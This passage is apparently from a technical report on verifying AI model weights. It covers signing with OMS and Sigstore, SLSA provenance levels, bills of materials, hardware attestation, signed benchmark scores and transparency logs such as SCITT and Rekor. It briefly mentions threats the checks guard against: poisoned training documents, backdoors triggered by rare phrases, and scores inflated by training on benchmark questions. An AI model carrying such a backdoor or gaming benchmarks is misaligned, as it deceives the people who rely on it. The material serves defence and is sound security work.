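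The same is true of the other small files. A different tokenizer gives the model different input for the same letter. Some models also come with *wrapper files*, scripts that load the model or pass requests to it, and a changed script can do anything that D's server permits. All of these files belong in the manifest. Hashing them takes almost no extra time because they are tiny compared with the weights.

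By default, OMS software covers every file in the folder except those belonging to the version-control program git. Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing* also lets the producer exclude other files, and its documentation gives two reasons to do so: a file may not affect the model's behaviour, or the producer may not intend to distribute it. The first reason applies to a README file but not to a chat template, which does affect the model's behaviour.

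Since version 1.1.0, the signature records which files the producer excluded from signing, and the checking program can skip those files automatically. If Lab A had excluded its chat template, D's verification could succeed even if someone had replaced the template in the folder. D should read the list of exclusions in the signed statement the first time it accepts a model from a new producer.

Consumers can create a similar gap themselves by using an option, also added in version 1.1.0, to ignore files that are in the folder but missing from the manifest. This is convenient if D keeps its own notes next to the model. But it also lets an intruder add a file without causing the check to fail, and some software automatically loads certain files whenever it finds them, so D should keep its notes somewhere else.

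The one good reason to check only some of the files is that a hub may offer the same model in several formats, such as Safetensors, which stores only data, and the riskier pickle. CoSAI points out that a manifest with a digest for each file lets D verify just the version it uses. This is safe as long as D checks every file its software will load and removes the others.

In a second proposal, *OMS model signature and other attestations*, ralphbean argues that Lab A's signed manifest should leave out attestations that other parties may later add to the same folder, such as a security company's scan results. If a project keeps all its attestations in one file and the manifest includes that file's digest, every new attestation breaks the original signature. The drawback of leaving them out is that someone could delete an unwelcome attestation and D's check would still pass. ralphbean answers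 that D can make a rule requiring the attestations it cares about.

People in the project disagree about what else the signed statement should contain. Maruseac and colleagues want to add details such as training data sources, the hardware used and compliance information, and CoSAI suggests a field for the *model card*, a standard description of a model. ralphbean would leave such information to separate attestations. I find ralphbean's case stronger for a model that passes between strangers. Lab A knows its files' digests at release, but it may want to correct its model card a month later, and it should not have to sign the weights again to do that. Information about how a model was made belongs in provenance attestations, which have their own format.

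### What a stranger needs for each kind of key

OMS lets the producer choose a signing method. The steps up to the statement are the same for every method, but the methods differ in what Lab A has to protect and what Hospital D must already have.

| Method | What Lab A has to protect | What Hospital D must already have |
|---|---|---|
| Bare key | A private key, for as long as it signs models | Lab A's public key |
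| Self-signed certificate | The same | Lab A's certificate |
| Certificate from an authority | The same | The authority's root certificate, and the name to expect |
| Keyless signing | An account or automated workflow | Sigstore's public root, the name to expect and the identity provider |

Signing with a bare key is the simplest option for Lab A, but the signature is the hardest for a stranger like D to check, since D has to get that exact key by a trustworthy route. A self-signed certificate has the same weakness, because it attaches a name to the key but only Lab A vouches for that name. Red Hat notes that many organisations' security policies discourage such certificates.

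An authority's certificate works well if D's computers already accept that authority. If the authority is internal to Lab A, D still has to exchange root certificates with each producer.

Keyless signing requires D to get only a name from Lab A. It is also the program's default, so a producer who has never thought about keys will use the method that is easiest for strangers to check.

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells users to download a model, its signature and NVIDIA's public certificate from the same catalogue's servers. An intruder who controlled those servers could replace all three, and the replacement signature would pass the check. Bob had the same problem with the package index. A user who saved the certificate a year ago, or who compares it with a copy from another source, is much better protected. NVIDIA is more careful about the checking program, and recommends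 that users compare its digest with an expected value before they install it.

D should also be careful about keys that arrive inside the bundle. According to Red Hat's description of the original format, a bundle signed with a bare key includes the public key itself as verification material. Anyone can make a bundle that contains their own key and a matching signature, so D must use the key it already has. Version 1.1.0 can compare a digest of D's key with the digest in the bundle. It warns users when an older bundle contains the key, and recommends signing again.

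Lab A can keep its private key on a hardware device that signs without ever releasing the key. This makes the key harder to steal, but D still needs the matching public key. In version 1.1.1, keys on such devices must use one of three elliptic curves, P-256, P-384 or P-521, and the option for ordinary key files also relies on elliptic curves. None of these algorithms is post-quantum, so a producer cannot use either option to make signatures under the newer NIST post-quantum standards.

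### Keyless signing step by step

When an engineer at Lab A uses keyless signing for the four files, this is what happens:

1. The program hashes the files and prepares the statement.
2. It opens a login page. The engineer logs in with Google, GitHub or Microsoft, which returns an *identity token*, a short-lived signed note that confirms the account.
3. The program creates a new pair of keys.
4. It sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, along with proof that it holds the private key.
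5. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to the account. The certificate is valid for about ten minutes.
6. The program signs the statement with the private key, which it then discards.
7. It submits the signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log for signatures. Rekor sends back a *receipt*, its signed proof that it has recorded the entry.
8. The program puts the certificate and the receipt into the bundle.

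The certificate will have expired by the time D checks the model, but the time recorded with the log entry shows that Lab A signed while it was still valid. A stolen key is of little use after the certificate's ten-minute validity period, because any new signature would have a later time.

Hashing a large model can take longer than the ten minutes a signing certificate lasts, so a certificate issued before hashing could expire before the program had anything to sign. The code in Sigstore's *model_signing.signing* avoids this by hashing the model first and then calling the signing service. The weights never leave Lab A's machine.

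An automated workflow can sign without anyone logging in. The program supports workflows on GitHub, GitLab, Google Cloud and Buildkite, and the platform confirms the workflow's identity. On GitHub, the name in the certificate includes the organisation, the project, the workflow file and the branch. For Lab A this is better than an engineer's email address, because engineers change jobs and D would have to learn a new name each time. The longer name is also more precise, because a signature from a test branch would not match the name D expects.

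Li signed a model with a GitHub account and points out that the check fails if the user enters Google as the identity provider.

D can check the signature without an internet connection. A Sigstore bundle contains both the certificate and the log's receipt, and the documentation for Tekton, a tool for automated software builds, gives this as the reason that bundles support offline verification (*OCI Storage Encoding Format*). A technician who carries the model into the clinical network on a drive can bring model.sig along. The machine inside also needs a reasonably recent copy of the trust root, which somebody has to bring in the same way.

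### The time it takes to hash a large model

The signing calculation is almost instant, whatever the size of the model, because it covers only the short statement. Hashing is the slow part, and according to Sigstore the time it takes should be proportional to the model's size on disk. D has to repeat the hashing to verify.

NVIDIA's catalogue lists a version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 at 131.43 gigabytes. If the weights were in a single file, one processor core hashing 500 megabytes per second would need 263 seconds, or nearly four and a half minutes, to hash it. That speed is a cautious assumption, since processors with special instructions for SHA-256 can be several times faster.

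The program can divide the hashing in two ways. It can hash several files at once, which suits large models because they usually come in several files. Hugging Face recommends pieces of about 20 gigabytes, according to Red Hat. Seven equal files on seven cores would take about 38 seconds. The program can also split each file into *shards* of one gigabyte and record a digest for each. Eight cores would finish the 132 shards here in about 34 seconds. The manifest grows longer, but even 132 entries take up only a few dozen kilobytes.

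| Model size | One core | Eight cores with shards | Read from a drive at 200 MB per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 GB | 10 seconds | 2 seconds | 25 seconds |
| 131 GB | 4 minutes 23 seconds | 34 seconds | 11 minutes |
| 1,000 GB | 33 minutes | 4 minutes 10 seconds | 83 minutes |

These figures are calculated from the assumed speed, not measured. The last column shows why extra cores do not always help. Eight cores at this speed need a disk that delivers four gigabytes per second. With a slow external drive, the cores spend most of their time waiting for data.

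The program also supports BLAKE3, a newer hash function that doesn't need shards because it divides its work among cores automatically. Sigstore may later hash individual *tensors*, the blocks of numbers that make up the weights. Red Hat also mentions the possibility of hashing on graphics processors, which would suit large models because their weights have to be loaded onto those processors anyway.

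The root digest depends on the hashing method. If Lab A hashes whole files and Company B hashes shards, they will get different root digests for the same model. Leaving out a README also changes the digest. The signature records which method the producer used, so D's program can detect and use the same one. But if another document refers to the model only by its root digest, the reader needs to know how the producer calculated it. A version of the program from securesign's *Model Transparency* has a command that prints the digest without signing anything, which makes digests easier to compare.

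How much the hashing time matters depends on how often D checks. Google (2025) recommends verifying a model before any use, including when someone uploads it to a hub or selects it for deployment. Ideally, according to CoSAI, the consumer would verify it again just before loading it into memory. This last check adds a few seconds to each start for Volunteer C's small quantised version, but it could add minutes to each server restart for a terabyte-sized model. An operator under pressure to restore a service may then be tempted to switch it off.

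### Who signs their models

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, before version 1.0 of the program was out. Some producers were already using signatures from the experimental version 0.2 in production, so version 1.0.1 had to restore support for them by reproducing the old version's behaviour "bug for bug".

NVIDIA's signature identifies who published a file, which may not be who trained the model. NVIDIA illustrates its "Signed" badge with the Llama 3.1 page. A user who checks that model against NVIDIA's certificate can confirm that NVIDIA released the files, but has to trust NVIDIA about Meta's part in the model. Likewise, when Company B and Volunteer C sign what they made from Lab A's weights, users have to trust them about Lab A's part.

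On Hugging Face, producers can upload a signature file with the model, as Cohere does for its Command models. But in late 2025, according to ralphbean, the hub had no feature for signing the uploads it received. The OMS roadmap included working with Hugging Face towards one. The difference from NGC is partly due to scale and control, since NVIDIA signs its own releases in its own publishing process, whereas Hugging Face hosts models from people it mostly doesn't know.

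A hub's signature would still be useful because it would record which bytes the hub received from which account, and it would travel with the files to mirrors and drives. After a break-in like the one in July 2026, users could compare their copies with the hub's signed record from the day of the upload, as long as the intruder had not reached the signing key. The hub's signature would also cover the many models whose producers never sign anything. But it would not protect users against a hub that was dishonest or already compromised when the file arrived.

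CoSAI also wants hubs to check producers' signatures on upload, so that they can reject invalid ones and detect files that the manifest doesn't list. It concedes that this adds little for consumers, who should verify the signature anyway. The check might help most with honest mistakes. If Volunteer C edits the chat template after signing and forgets to sign again, the hub could tell C before Hospital D downloads the model and takes the invalid signature for an attack.

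## Stating how a model was made

Lab A has to sign a second statement, a *provenance* attestation, to tell Hospital D how it trained its model. D then has to decide how much of the attestation to believe.

### The parts of a provenance statement

Lab A can state how a model was made in the same in-toto format that holds its signed manifest. An in-toto statement has a subject (the artifact described), a *predicate type* and a predicate (what the signer asserts about the artifact). The predicate type labels the kind of statement, such as provenance or a scan result, so that software can look for the right fields.

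Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, software matches a statement to an artifact by digest alone, so a renamed copy of Lab A's model still matches, and an intruder can't make another file match by giving it the same name. A subject can carry several digests made with different hash functions, and one match is enough. D should therefore accept matches only from hash functions it considers secure, because an attacker could exploit an outdated one to make a different file match.

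The usual predicate for provenance comes from SLSA (pronounced "salsa"), short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, a set of industry guidelines for protecting software on its way from source code to user. SLSA designed the predicate for software builds, but its fields also fit a training job. A short statement for Lab A's model might look like this, with invented values, and with plain words where the real format has web addresses:

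```
subject:                    Lab A's model, root digest e1a7…
predicateType:              SLSA provenance, version 1
predicate:
  buildDefinition:
    buildType:              Lab A training job, version 2
    externalParameters:     code branch "main", settings "release"
    resolvedDependencies:   training code    digest 61fc…
                            settings file    digest a20b…
                            prepared text    digest c94e…
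  runDetails:
    builder.id:             Lab A training cluster
    metadata:               started 3 August, finished 21 September
```

The build type identifies the procedure. The external parameters are the choices of whoever started the job. D has to check them and should reject any it does not recognise, because a setting such as "skip the data filter" could change the model. The resolved dependencies are the files the job used. The builder ID stands for all the software, hardware and people D has to trust to have run the job faithfully and recorded it correctly. D should also accept only particular pairs of signer and builder. In SLSA's example, GitHub may sign for its own build service but not for Google's.

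For a model, the list of dependencies is the weakest part of the statement. SLSA requires only a best effort to complete it, even at its highest build level. A training job could fetch an extra dataset halfway through without it ever appearing in the list, although D probably wants to know about the training data most.

### Three build levels

How far D can rely on a provenance statement depends on how hard it is to forge. SLSA's *Build* track defines three levels:

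| Level | What it requires | Whom Hospital D has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The build platform generates provenance automatically, but may leave it unsigned or incomplete | Anyone who could have written or edited the provenance |
| 2 | A hosted build platform generates the provenance and signs it | The platform, and every developer who can influence the build |
| 3 | The platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key out of their reach | The platform and the people who run it |

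Level 1 catches mistakes, such as a release that Lab A trained with last month's settings. At level 2, an impostor who uploads a model under a name like Lab A's cannot produce provenance that points to Lab A's code. But anyone who gets their own code into the build can still obtain valid provenance for malware. SLSA reports that this happened in an attack on dozens of JavaScript packages in May 2026.

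At level 3, the platform has to stop a build from reading the signing key, planting files in a cache that another build uses, or leaving anything behind that affects the next one. This is harder on a training cluster than on a service that compiles programs, because training jobs routinely read cached datasets and resume from *checkpoints*, intermediate copies of the weights that earlier jobs saved.

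On GitHub, developers reach level 3 by calling a shared workflow instead of writing their own, so users have to trust whoever controls that workflow. If Lab A owns its training cluster, Lab A is the platform's operator, so level 3 protects D against a rogue engineer or a stolen password at Lab A, but not against Lab A itself. SLSA does not address organisations that produce malicious software on purpose. If a cloud company ran the platform and signed the provenance, Lab A would have to deceive or recruit that company to falsify it. A level also applies to only one artifact, so Company B's fine-tuned model could be at level 3 while Lab A's model has no provenance.

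CoSAI has its own three *maturity levels* for model signing, which are easy to confuse with SLSA's. At level 1 (basic artifact integrity), a signature ties the model's files to their creator. At level 2 (signature chaining and lineage), signatures also link the model to the models and other components it came from. At level 3 (structured attestations), the producer adds structured attestations about how it developed the model and whether the model complies with rules, and consumers can check these automatically against their policies.

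SLSA's levels reflect how hard the evidence is to forge, while CoSAI's reflect how much it covers. Under CoSAI's short definitions, Lab A could reach the top level with detailed statements that an employee typed by hand, though such statements would not meet even SLSA's level 1. CoSAI expects partners to be at different levels and wants a consumer's system to fall back on whatever evidence exists. Hospital D will need to do this because a volunteer like C may never provide more than a plain signature.

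### Who approved the training code

Provenance can show which version of the training code a job used, but not who approved that version. SLSA's *Source* track, new in version 1.2, has four levels for this:

- **Level 1:** The organisation keeps its code in a version-control system.
- **Level 2:** The system that hosts the code preserves an unbroken history. For each change, it also issues a record of who made it, when, and which controls were in force.
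- **Level 3:** The host enforces the organisation's own rules, such as required tests, on the protected branches.
- **Level 4:** Two trusted people have to agree to every change to those branches.

If Lab A switches a rule off for a day, it can claim to have enforced the rule continuously only from a later change. But an organisation may exempt an authorised bot from a rule such as two-person review. D has to trust both the host that issues these records and the administrators who configure it.

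At level 4, a single engineer cannot quietly add a line that skips a safety filter. Review works less well for data. SLSA requires the host to show reviewers readable comparisons of plain-text changes, but only recommends the equivalent for other kinds of file. In an afternoon, two people can review a script that filters training text. They can't read a new dataset of several hundred gigabytes, though they can check where it came from and sample it.

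### Why nobody can repeat the training

For ordinary software, D could check the build without relying on the original builder's word. An independent group can compile the same source code on its own machines and compare the digest of the result with the published one. If the build is *reproducible*, meaning the same source always gives the same bytes, a mismatch reveals tampering. Some groups also publish their rebuilt copies, and users who install those avoid an attack on the original build platform.

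This does not work for training, because two runs with the same code and data usually end with different weights. Even a new graphics driver can change the result. A lab can make training reproducible by having its software do the arithmetic in a fixed order on fixed hardware, though this slows training, so Cesarano and Monperrus slightly overstate the problem when they call training inherently non-reproducible. To compare digests, an outsider would still need the same hardware, the same data (often private) and enough money to repeat weeks of training. For a large model, hardly anyone outside the lab has all of these.

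The records a lab keeps during training are the only authoritative account of how the model was trained. A lab that loses them cannot reconstruct them, whereas a software company can in principle replace a lost build log by running the build again.

Cesarano and Monperrus's most practical proposal is to reduce how much consumers have to take on trust. Preparing data, converting file formats and quantising can all be deterministic, so other people can repeat those steps and compare digests. Only the training step then needs evidence about the process. For example, an auditor with access to Lab A's raw text could prepare it again and check whether the result's digest matches the c94e… in the provenance.

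They also suggest working out how much honest training runs vary and testing whether a rerun agrees with the published model within that range. This might suit a short job such as Company B's fine-tuning, but it would be weak evidence against sabotage, because a backdoor that responds to one rare phrase would barely change the model's average results.

### Lists of ingredients

A *bill of materials* for a model lists what went into it, such as the base model, the datasets and the software libraries. The two main formats are SPDX and CycloneDX. SLSA compares this list to a food ingredient label, and its own levels to the hygiene rules and tamper-proof seals that make the label credible.

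Cesarano and Monperrus recount an incident from late 2023, when the Stanford Internet Observatory found 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B. This dataset of five billion samples had been used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion, from which many other models were derived. Nobody could list all the affected models. If each had come with an accurate bill of materials, a search for the dataset's name would have found them.

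An unsigned list doesn't prove who compiled it or that it is complete. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) objects that SPDX and CycloneDX record a model's lineage without any cryptographic verification. If the producer signs the list as an attestation, D knows who compiled it but still has to trust that party to have left nothing out.

Even an honest producer may leave out a great deal. Cesarano and Monperrus examined 48 widely used open-source AI projects, which name 4,664 direct dependencies; including indirect dependencies brings the total to 11,508 packages. Software can list these packages automatically, but somebody has to declare the datasets. The formats are mature, so the main uncertainty is how carefully producers fill them in.

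### A proposed chain from data to answers

Sharif's own proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards. It would link five kinds of signed record, each containing the digest of the one before:

1. The *training data* record has one fingerprint for the whole collection, along with statements about licences and screening.
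2. The *weights* record identifies the trained model.
3. The *quantisation* record, which is optional, ties a compressed model to its original and gives the rounding error in each layer.
4. The *deployment* record ties a signing key to one running copy of the model.
5. The *inference* record is a signature on each answer that the copy gives.

The fingerprint in the first record is the top of a *Merkle tree*, which a program builds by hashing digests together in pairs until only one remains. Lab A could use the tree to prove to a publisher that a particular article was in the collection without revealing the other contents.

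But the chain does not prove that Lab A trained on that collection. The weights record only cites the data record, so Lab A could list a clean collection and train on a different one. A signed screening result also does not prove that the collection is clean. In Sharif's sample record, screening flagged none of 15 million documents. Sharif also cites research in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise a language model of any size. In a collection of 15 million, that is fewer than two in every 100,000, so the signed result is reliable only if the screening method can detect poisoned documents that rare.

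D can verify only that each signer made its record and referred to a particular earlier one. D has to trust all the signers, and a thief with a provider's root key could forge any record from that provider. The draft also has consumers fetch keys from the provider's own website, which makes them depend again on public web certificates. It allows only ECDSA with the P-256 curve for signatures, and Sharif leaves post-quantum signatures to a later version.

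The proposal is at an early stage. Its only author works for a small London company, CyberSecAI. The first version is dated 31 March 2026 and expired on 2 October 2026. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, so the proposal's presence on the IETF's website doesn't mean the IETF supports it.

### Evidence from the processor

With signed records of this kind, D has to trust a person's or organisation's account of what happened. *Hardware attestation*, in which a processor signs a report of what it ran, replaces some of that trust with trust in the chip's maker. The job runs in a *trusted execution environment*, a part of the computer that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and from the machine's administrators.

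Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, built a prototype for language models on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor. It covers training, fine-tuning, quantisation and evaluation. If Company B used it for fine-tuning, the job would go roughly as follows:

1. B starts a protected virtual machine, and the processor records a digest of the machine's software.
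2. The machine obtains a signed report from the graphics processor about that processor's own configuration.
3. It hashes Lab A's model and the medical texts as it reads them.
4. It fine-tunes the model and hashes the result.
5. The processor binds all these digests into a report, which a special Intel program signs.
6. D checks the report against information from Intel and NVIDIA, and compares the digest of the result with the model it received.

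For step 3, the prototype uses a hash that gives the same result whatever order the data arrives in. Training software usually reads its data in random order from a disk outside the protected machine, so an ordinary digest of the data as it arrives would be different each time.

The report shows that particular software produced this file from a particular base model and particular texts. B can keep its texts secret, because the report contains only their digests. But a digest of a secret dataset means little to D unless someone D trusts has examined the data and can vouch for that digest.

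The prototype added less than 11% to the running time of common operations. The stated aim was low overhead compared with other work on the same protected hardware, so this figure probably excludes the overhead of the protection itself.

They excluded physical attacks, such as tapping the memory connections or swapping the graphics processor. They also left to other work any defences against *side channels*, which leak secrets through clues such as timing. Excluding physical attacks matters a good deal when a producer trains on its own premises, because the organisation that D wants to check then has physical access to the machine.

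*Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, November 2026), by an overlapping team, describes another weakness in existing systems, which attest to how the protected machine was configured at the start but not to how it behaved afterwards. An attacker who exploited a bug in a machine-learning library could replace the weights after the machine had hashed them, and the report would look the same.

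The proposed remedy, EVOLVE, rewrites the program so that a monitor checks its writes to memory and records any violation. In tests on small classifiers answering requests, each request took on average 1.07 times as long with decision trees and 2.13 times as long with small neural networks. This workload is very different from training a language model.

Scale is a further obstacle. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes full-scale training inside an ordinary processor's protected area as often impractical, especially for large models. It proposes a compromise for older graphics processors that lack this protection. The protected area holds the model, sends the heavy arithmetic to the graphics processor, and recomputes a random selection of the results to catch cheating. Cesarano and Monperrus report that hardware attestation does not yet exist at the scale of the largest training runs.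 Hardware attestation is therefore more realistic for Company B's fine-tuning than for Lab A's original training.

*Zero-knowledge proofs* would remove the need to trust a chip maker. They are mathematical proofs that a computation was correct, and anyone can check them without seeing the data. For logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of model, EVOLVE cites proofs that take 518 to 4,200 times as long as the training. At that rate, the proof for a one-hour training job would take between three weeks and nearly six months.

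### Signed benchmark scores

Lab A's signature on its score of 71% on medical benchmark M shows only that Lab A reported that score. Even a correct score can mislead, because Lab A may have trained the model on the benchmark's questions, or run the test ten times and reported the best result. D can check more if the statement also gives digests for the benchmark, the testing program and its settings, because someone else can then repeat the test.

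The score also applies to only one digest. Hospital D wants to run Volunteer C's quantised version of B's model, which has a different digest, so software that matches statements by digest will correctly not apply Lab A's score to it. Cesarano and Monperrus report that quantisation can measurably affect accuracy on tasks that need precise numerical reasoning, and patients' letters contain many drug doses. D needs a score for C's file, from C or someone else.

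*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a stronger kind of score. An auditor and the model's producer load the model, the benchmark and the testing program into a trusted execution environment. The environment runs the test, hardware attestation ties the score to all three, and a public registry publishes the result. The producer can keep its weights secret, and the auditor can do the same with the questions. Keeping the questions secret also makes it harder to train a model on them. The researchers built a prototype and ran typical audit benchmarks on Llama 3.1.

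With this method, D no longer has to trust Lab A's report of the score, but it has to trust the hardware and the auditor's choice of test. A good score may not predict how well the model summarises letters. The method is most useful when the weights or the questions are secret. Lab A publishes its weights, so anyone who has the benchmark can rerun it.

### Letting someone else check the evidence

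A small hospital is unlikely to have the staff to evaluate provenance, source records and hardware reports. SLSA's *verification summary* format allows a trusted checker to do this once and sign the result for others. Suppose a hospital association takes on the job. Lab A shows it the evidence, some of it in confidence, and the association compares this with a written policy. It then signs a short statement with these fields:

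| Field | Value for Lab A's model |
|---|---|
| Subject | Root digest e1a7… |
| Verifier | The hospital association's checking service |
| Time verified | 1 October 2026 |
| Policy | The association's policy for medical models, with its digest |
| Result | PASSED |
| Verified levels | SLSA build level 3 |

D checks the association's signature, the digest and the name of the model, and then reads the result. Checking the signature alone is not enough, because a summary that records a failure also has a valid signature. D should also read the policy at least once, since "passed" means only that the model met that policy.

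Summaries suit model producers who don't want to publish their methods. Lab A could show its list of datasets only to the association, and D would still learn that the association had examined it. But D has to trust the association's competence and honesty without seeing the evidence. SLSA has included the format for several versions, so the harder task is to find an organisation that hospitals trust and that is willing to do the checking.

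Systems that host source code must issue similar summaries for the source track. The track has four levels, but the specification's list of values for these summaries stops at level 3, apparently by oversight. A host that enforces two-person review may therefore have to report it as an additional property.

Two optional fields are worth asking for. One counts the artifact's dependencies at each SLSA level. If this field is empty, the checker is asserting that there are no dependencies, whereas if it is missing, the checker is making no claim about them. The other lists the attestations the checker examined, with their digests. If Lab A's model later turned out to have a backdoor, an investigator could use that list to see which documents the association had examined before passing the model.

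## Recording signed statements in a transparency log

Suppose Lab A signs a statement for Hospital D that its training data contained no patient records, and signs another for a research company that the data contained two million. Both signatures are valid, and neither recipient will notice the contradiction unless they compare their statements. Showing different people conflicting versions of what should be one record is called *equivocation*. Lab A could also remove an awkward statement from its website and later deny having made it.

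A transparency log makes both harder. If D accepts only statements that come with a receipt from a public log, Lab A has to put every statement it wants D to believe where the research company can also find it, and it cannot remove the statement afterwards. This deters Lab A only if somebody monitors the log. The cryptography engineer Valsorda extends Gaynor's comparison with backups to logs in *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, arguing that a log nobody monitors is as useless as a signature nobody checks.

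The programming language Go already relies on such a log. Google records the digest of every version of a module (a package of code) that its download service handles, and the Go tools check each download against the log. If Google's server sent one user an altered module, either the check would fail or the altered module's digest would be in the log, where the module's author could find it.

### Eight entries and three hashes

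A log cannot send Hospital D its whole contents every time D checks a statement. Its operator therefore arranges the entries in a Merkle tree, like the training data in Sharif's proposal. With eight entries, whose hashes are H1 to H8, the tree looks like this:

```
                      root
            ___________|___________
           |                       |
         H1-4                    H5-8
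       ____|____               ____|____
      |         |             |         |
    H1-2      H3-4          H5-6      H7-8
    _|_       _|_           _|_       _|_
   |   |     |   |         |   |     |   |
   H1  H2    H3  H4        H5  H6    H7  H8
```

The operator then signs the root. A signed root, together with the number of entries it covers, is a *checkpoint*. Suppose Lab A's statement is the sixth entry. The log sends D the statement's position, the size of the tree and three hashes: H5, H7-8 and H1-4. D does the rest:

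1. It hashes Lab A's statement to get H6.
2. It hashes H5 and H6 together to get H5-6.
3. It hashes H5-6 and H7-8 together to get H5-8.
4. It hashes H1-4 and H5-8 together to get the root.
5. It checks the log's signature on that root.

The three hashes and the position make up an *inclusion proof*. If one character of the statement were different, D would compute a different root and the signature would not match. The operator could fake a proof for a missing entry only by finding other data with the same digest, which a secure hash function prevents.

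Each level added to the tree doubles the number of entries it can hold and adds one hash to the proof. A proof in a tree of *n* entries therefore needs at most log₂ *n* hashes, rounded up. For a billion entries, that is 30 hashes, because 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion. Thirty SHA-256 hashes take up 960 bytes. Cloudflare's *Certificate Transparency for Sectigo 'Tiger2026h2'* shows a log of web certificates with about 1.54 billion entries, where a proof needs up to 31 hashes. The log is growing by about 428,000 entries an hour, so no proof will need a 32nd hash for about two months at that rate.

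An inclusion proof covers only one checkpoint. The operator might replace the third entry next week, rebuild the tree and sign a new root. A *consistency proof* lets a verifier detect this by checking that the old tree is the beginning of the new one. Say D kept the checkpoint from when the log had four entries, whose root was H1-4. The log now has eight entries and sends D H5-8. D hashes H1-4 and H5-8 together and compares the result with the new root. If the operator had changed the third entry, the two would not match. The proof is also short when the log sizes are not powers of two. *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts*, by Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, gives an example in which six hashes connect a log of 20 entries to the same log at 104.

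The receipt format deliberately omits the root. D's software has to compute it from the statement and the proof before it can check the signature, so even a carelessly written program cannot verify the signature and skip the proof.

### The IETF's architecture for logs

The receipt format is part of a larger design called SCITT, short for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, set it out, and the IETF published it in June 2026 as RFC 9943. Unlike Sharif's draft, it has the IETF's approval as a proposed standard. It has four main roles:

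| Role | Task | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Signs statements about an artifact | Lab A, or a company that tests Lab A's model |
| Transparency service | Decides what to admit, keeps the log and issues receipts | A service run by a hospital association |
| Relying party | Checks the statement and its receipt | Hospital D |
| Auditor | Replays the log to see whether the service followed its own rules | Anyone with access to the log |

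The service's rules for admission are its *registration policy*. Every service has to authenticate the issuer, but otherwise the operator decides how strict to be. The hospital association might admit statements only from producers it has vetted, or only in certain formats. The operator has to enter the policy in the log as a signed statement, along with the trust roots it accepts, and must apply the latest version. An auditor can then check whether any past entry met the rules in force when it was added.

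Lab A registers a statement in five steps:

1. Lab A's software authenticates itself to the service. Someone else may also submit the statement on Lab A's behalf.
2. The service verifies Lab A's signature and checks that the required fields are present, including the names of the issuer and the subject.
3. It applies its registration policy.
4. It adds the statement to the log.
5. It returns a receipt, either immediately or later, but never before the statement is in the log.

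Lab A publishes the signed statement with the receipt attached. D can check both offline, as it can check a Sigstore bundle.

Lab A cannot submit its existing model.sig file because SCITT requires signatures in COSE, a compact binary format, whereas OMS uses DSSE envelopes. Lab A could reuse the in-toto statement inside the envelope, but it would have to sign it again in COSE. The surrounding standards are also unfinished. In late November 2026, IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* listed the document on how software should communicate with a SCITT service as awaiting publication. A proposal for logging releases of model weights existed only as an eight-page individual draft.

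### Receipts from several services

Lab A can register the same statement with several services, such as one run by the hospital association and another run by a cloud company, and attach the independent receipts it gets from each. Hospital D may trust only the association's receipt, while a bank that uses the same model may trust only the cloud company's. Unconnected organisations can therefore rely on the same statement without first agreeing on one central log.

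D must still trust at least one service and obtain that service's key as carefully as any other trust root. Birkholz and colleagues allow D to check only the receipt and skip Lab A's signature, since the service has already verified it. D would then be relying on the service to establish who signed. Checking both takes almost no extra work and removes that reliance. D must also decide whether to believe Lab A, because different issuers can register contradictory statements about the same model and the service need not resolve the contradiction.

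A cautious consumer could demand receipts from two services, so that one corrupt operator could not deceive it. This works only if the checking software counts separate logs. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-49834* describes a flaw in Sigstore's Go library, which counted entries instead, so a single compromised log could satisfy a rule that required several. Version 1.2.0 fixed the flaw, which OSV's *GO-2026-5952* (2026) listed in July.

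### Sigstore's log

Rekor, the log that keyless signing uses, has been running since 2021.

| | SCITT | Rekor |
|---|---|---|
| What it is | A design that anyone can implement | Software, with a public service already running |
| Who can add entries | Whoever the registration policy admits | Anyone with a valid signature in a supported format |
| What the log keeps | The signed statement, or only cryptographic data such as its hash | The digest, the signature, and the certificate or key |
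| Where the consumer finds the proof | In a receipt attached to the statement | In the Sigstore bundle |

The public service now runs two versions of the log side by side. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*, published in October 2025, announced a redesigned log that is cheaper to run, and Sigstore (2026) expected to make it the default within months. Sigstore has since decided to keep version 1 as the default "for the foreseeable future", because version 2 requires changes to client software and the move to post-quantum signatures will require further changes. Producers can still choose version 2.

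Version 2 starts a new log each year and publishes its entries as static files that anyone can download in bulk. It leaves timestamps to a separate service and no longer has a search index. It also stores no attestations, so Lab A has to keep its provenance statement with the model. The newest client software sends the log only a digest of such a statement.

A producer that accepts Sigstore's default, version 1, gets the log that is harder to monitor. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* describes how the developers of AICR, an NVIDIA project, tried to find signatures that somebody else had made in the project's name. Version 1 has no search by the name in a certificate, so they had to read every entry, and their scan ran about 50 times slower than the log grew. With version 2 they can fetch 256 entries at a time, and one process keeps up. A producer could instead query the copy of the public log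 that OpenSSF's *Announcing the Sigstore Transparency Log Research Dataset* describes, but a copy might omit an entry, and OpenSSF advises producers to watch the log directly.

According to Sigstore, an intruder who controlled Rekor could change the recorded time of a signature and so make one produced with an expired certificate look valid. The intruder could also deny that a genuine entry existed. Sigstore's *Security model* says the operator could forge times much more easily over short periods than over long ones.

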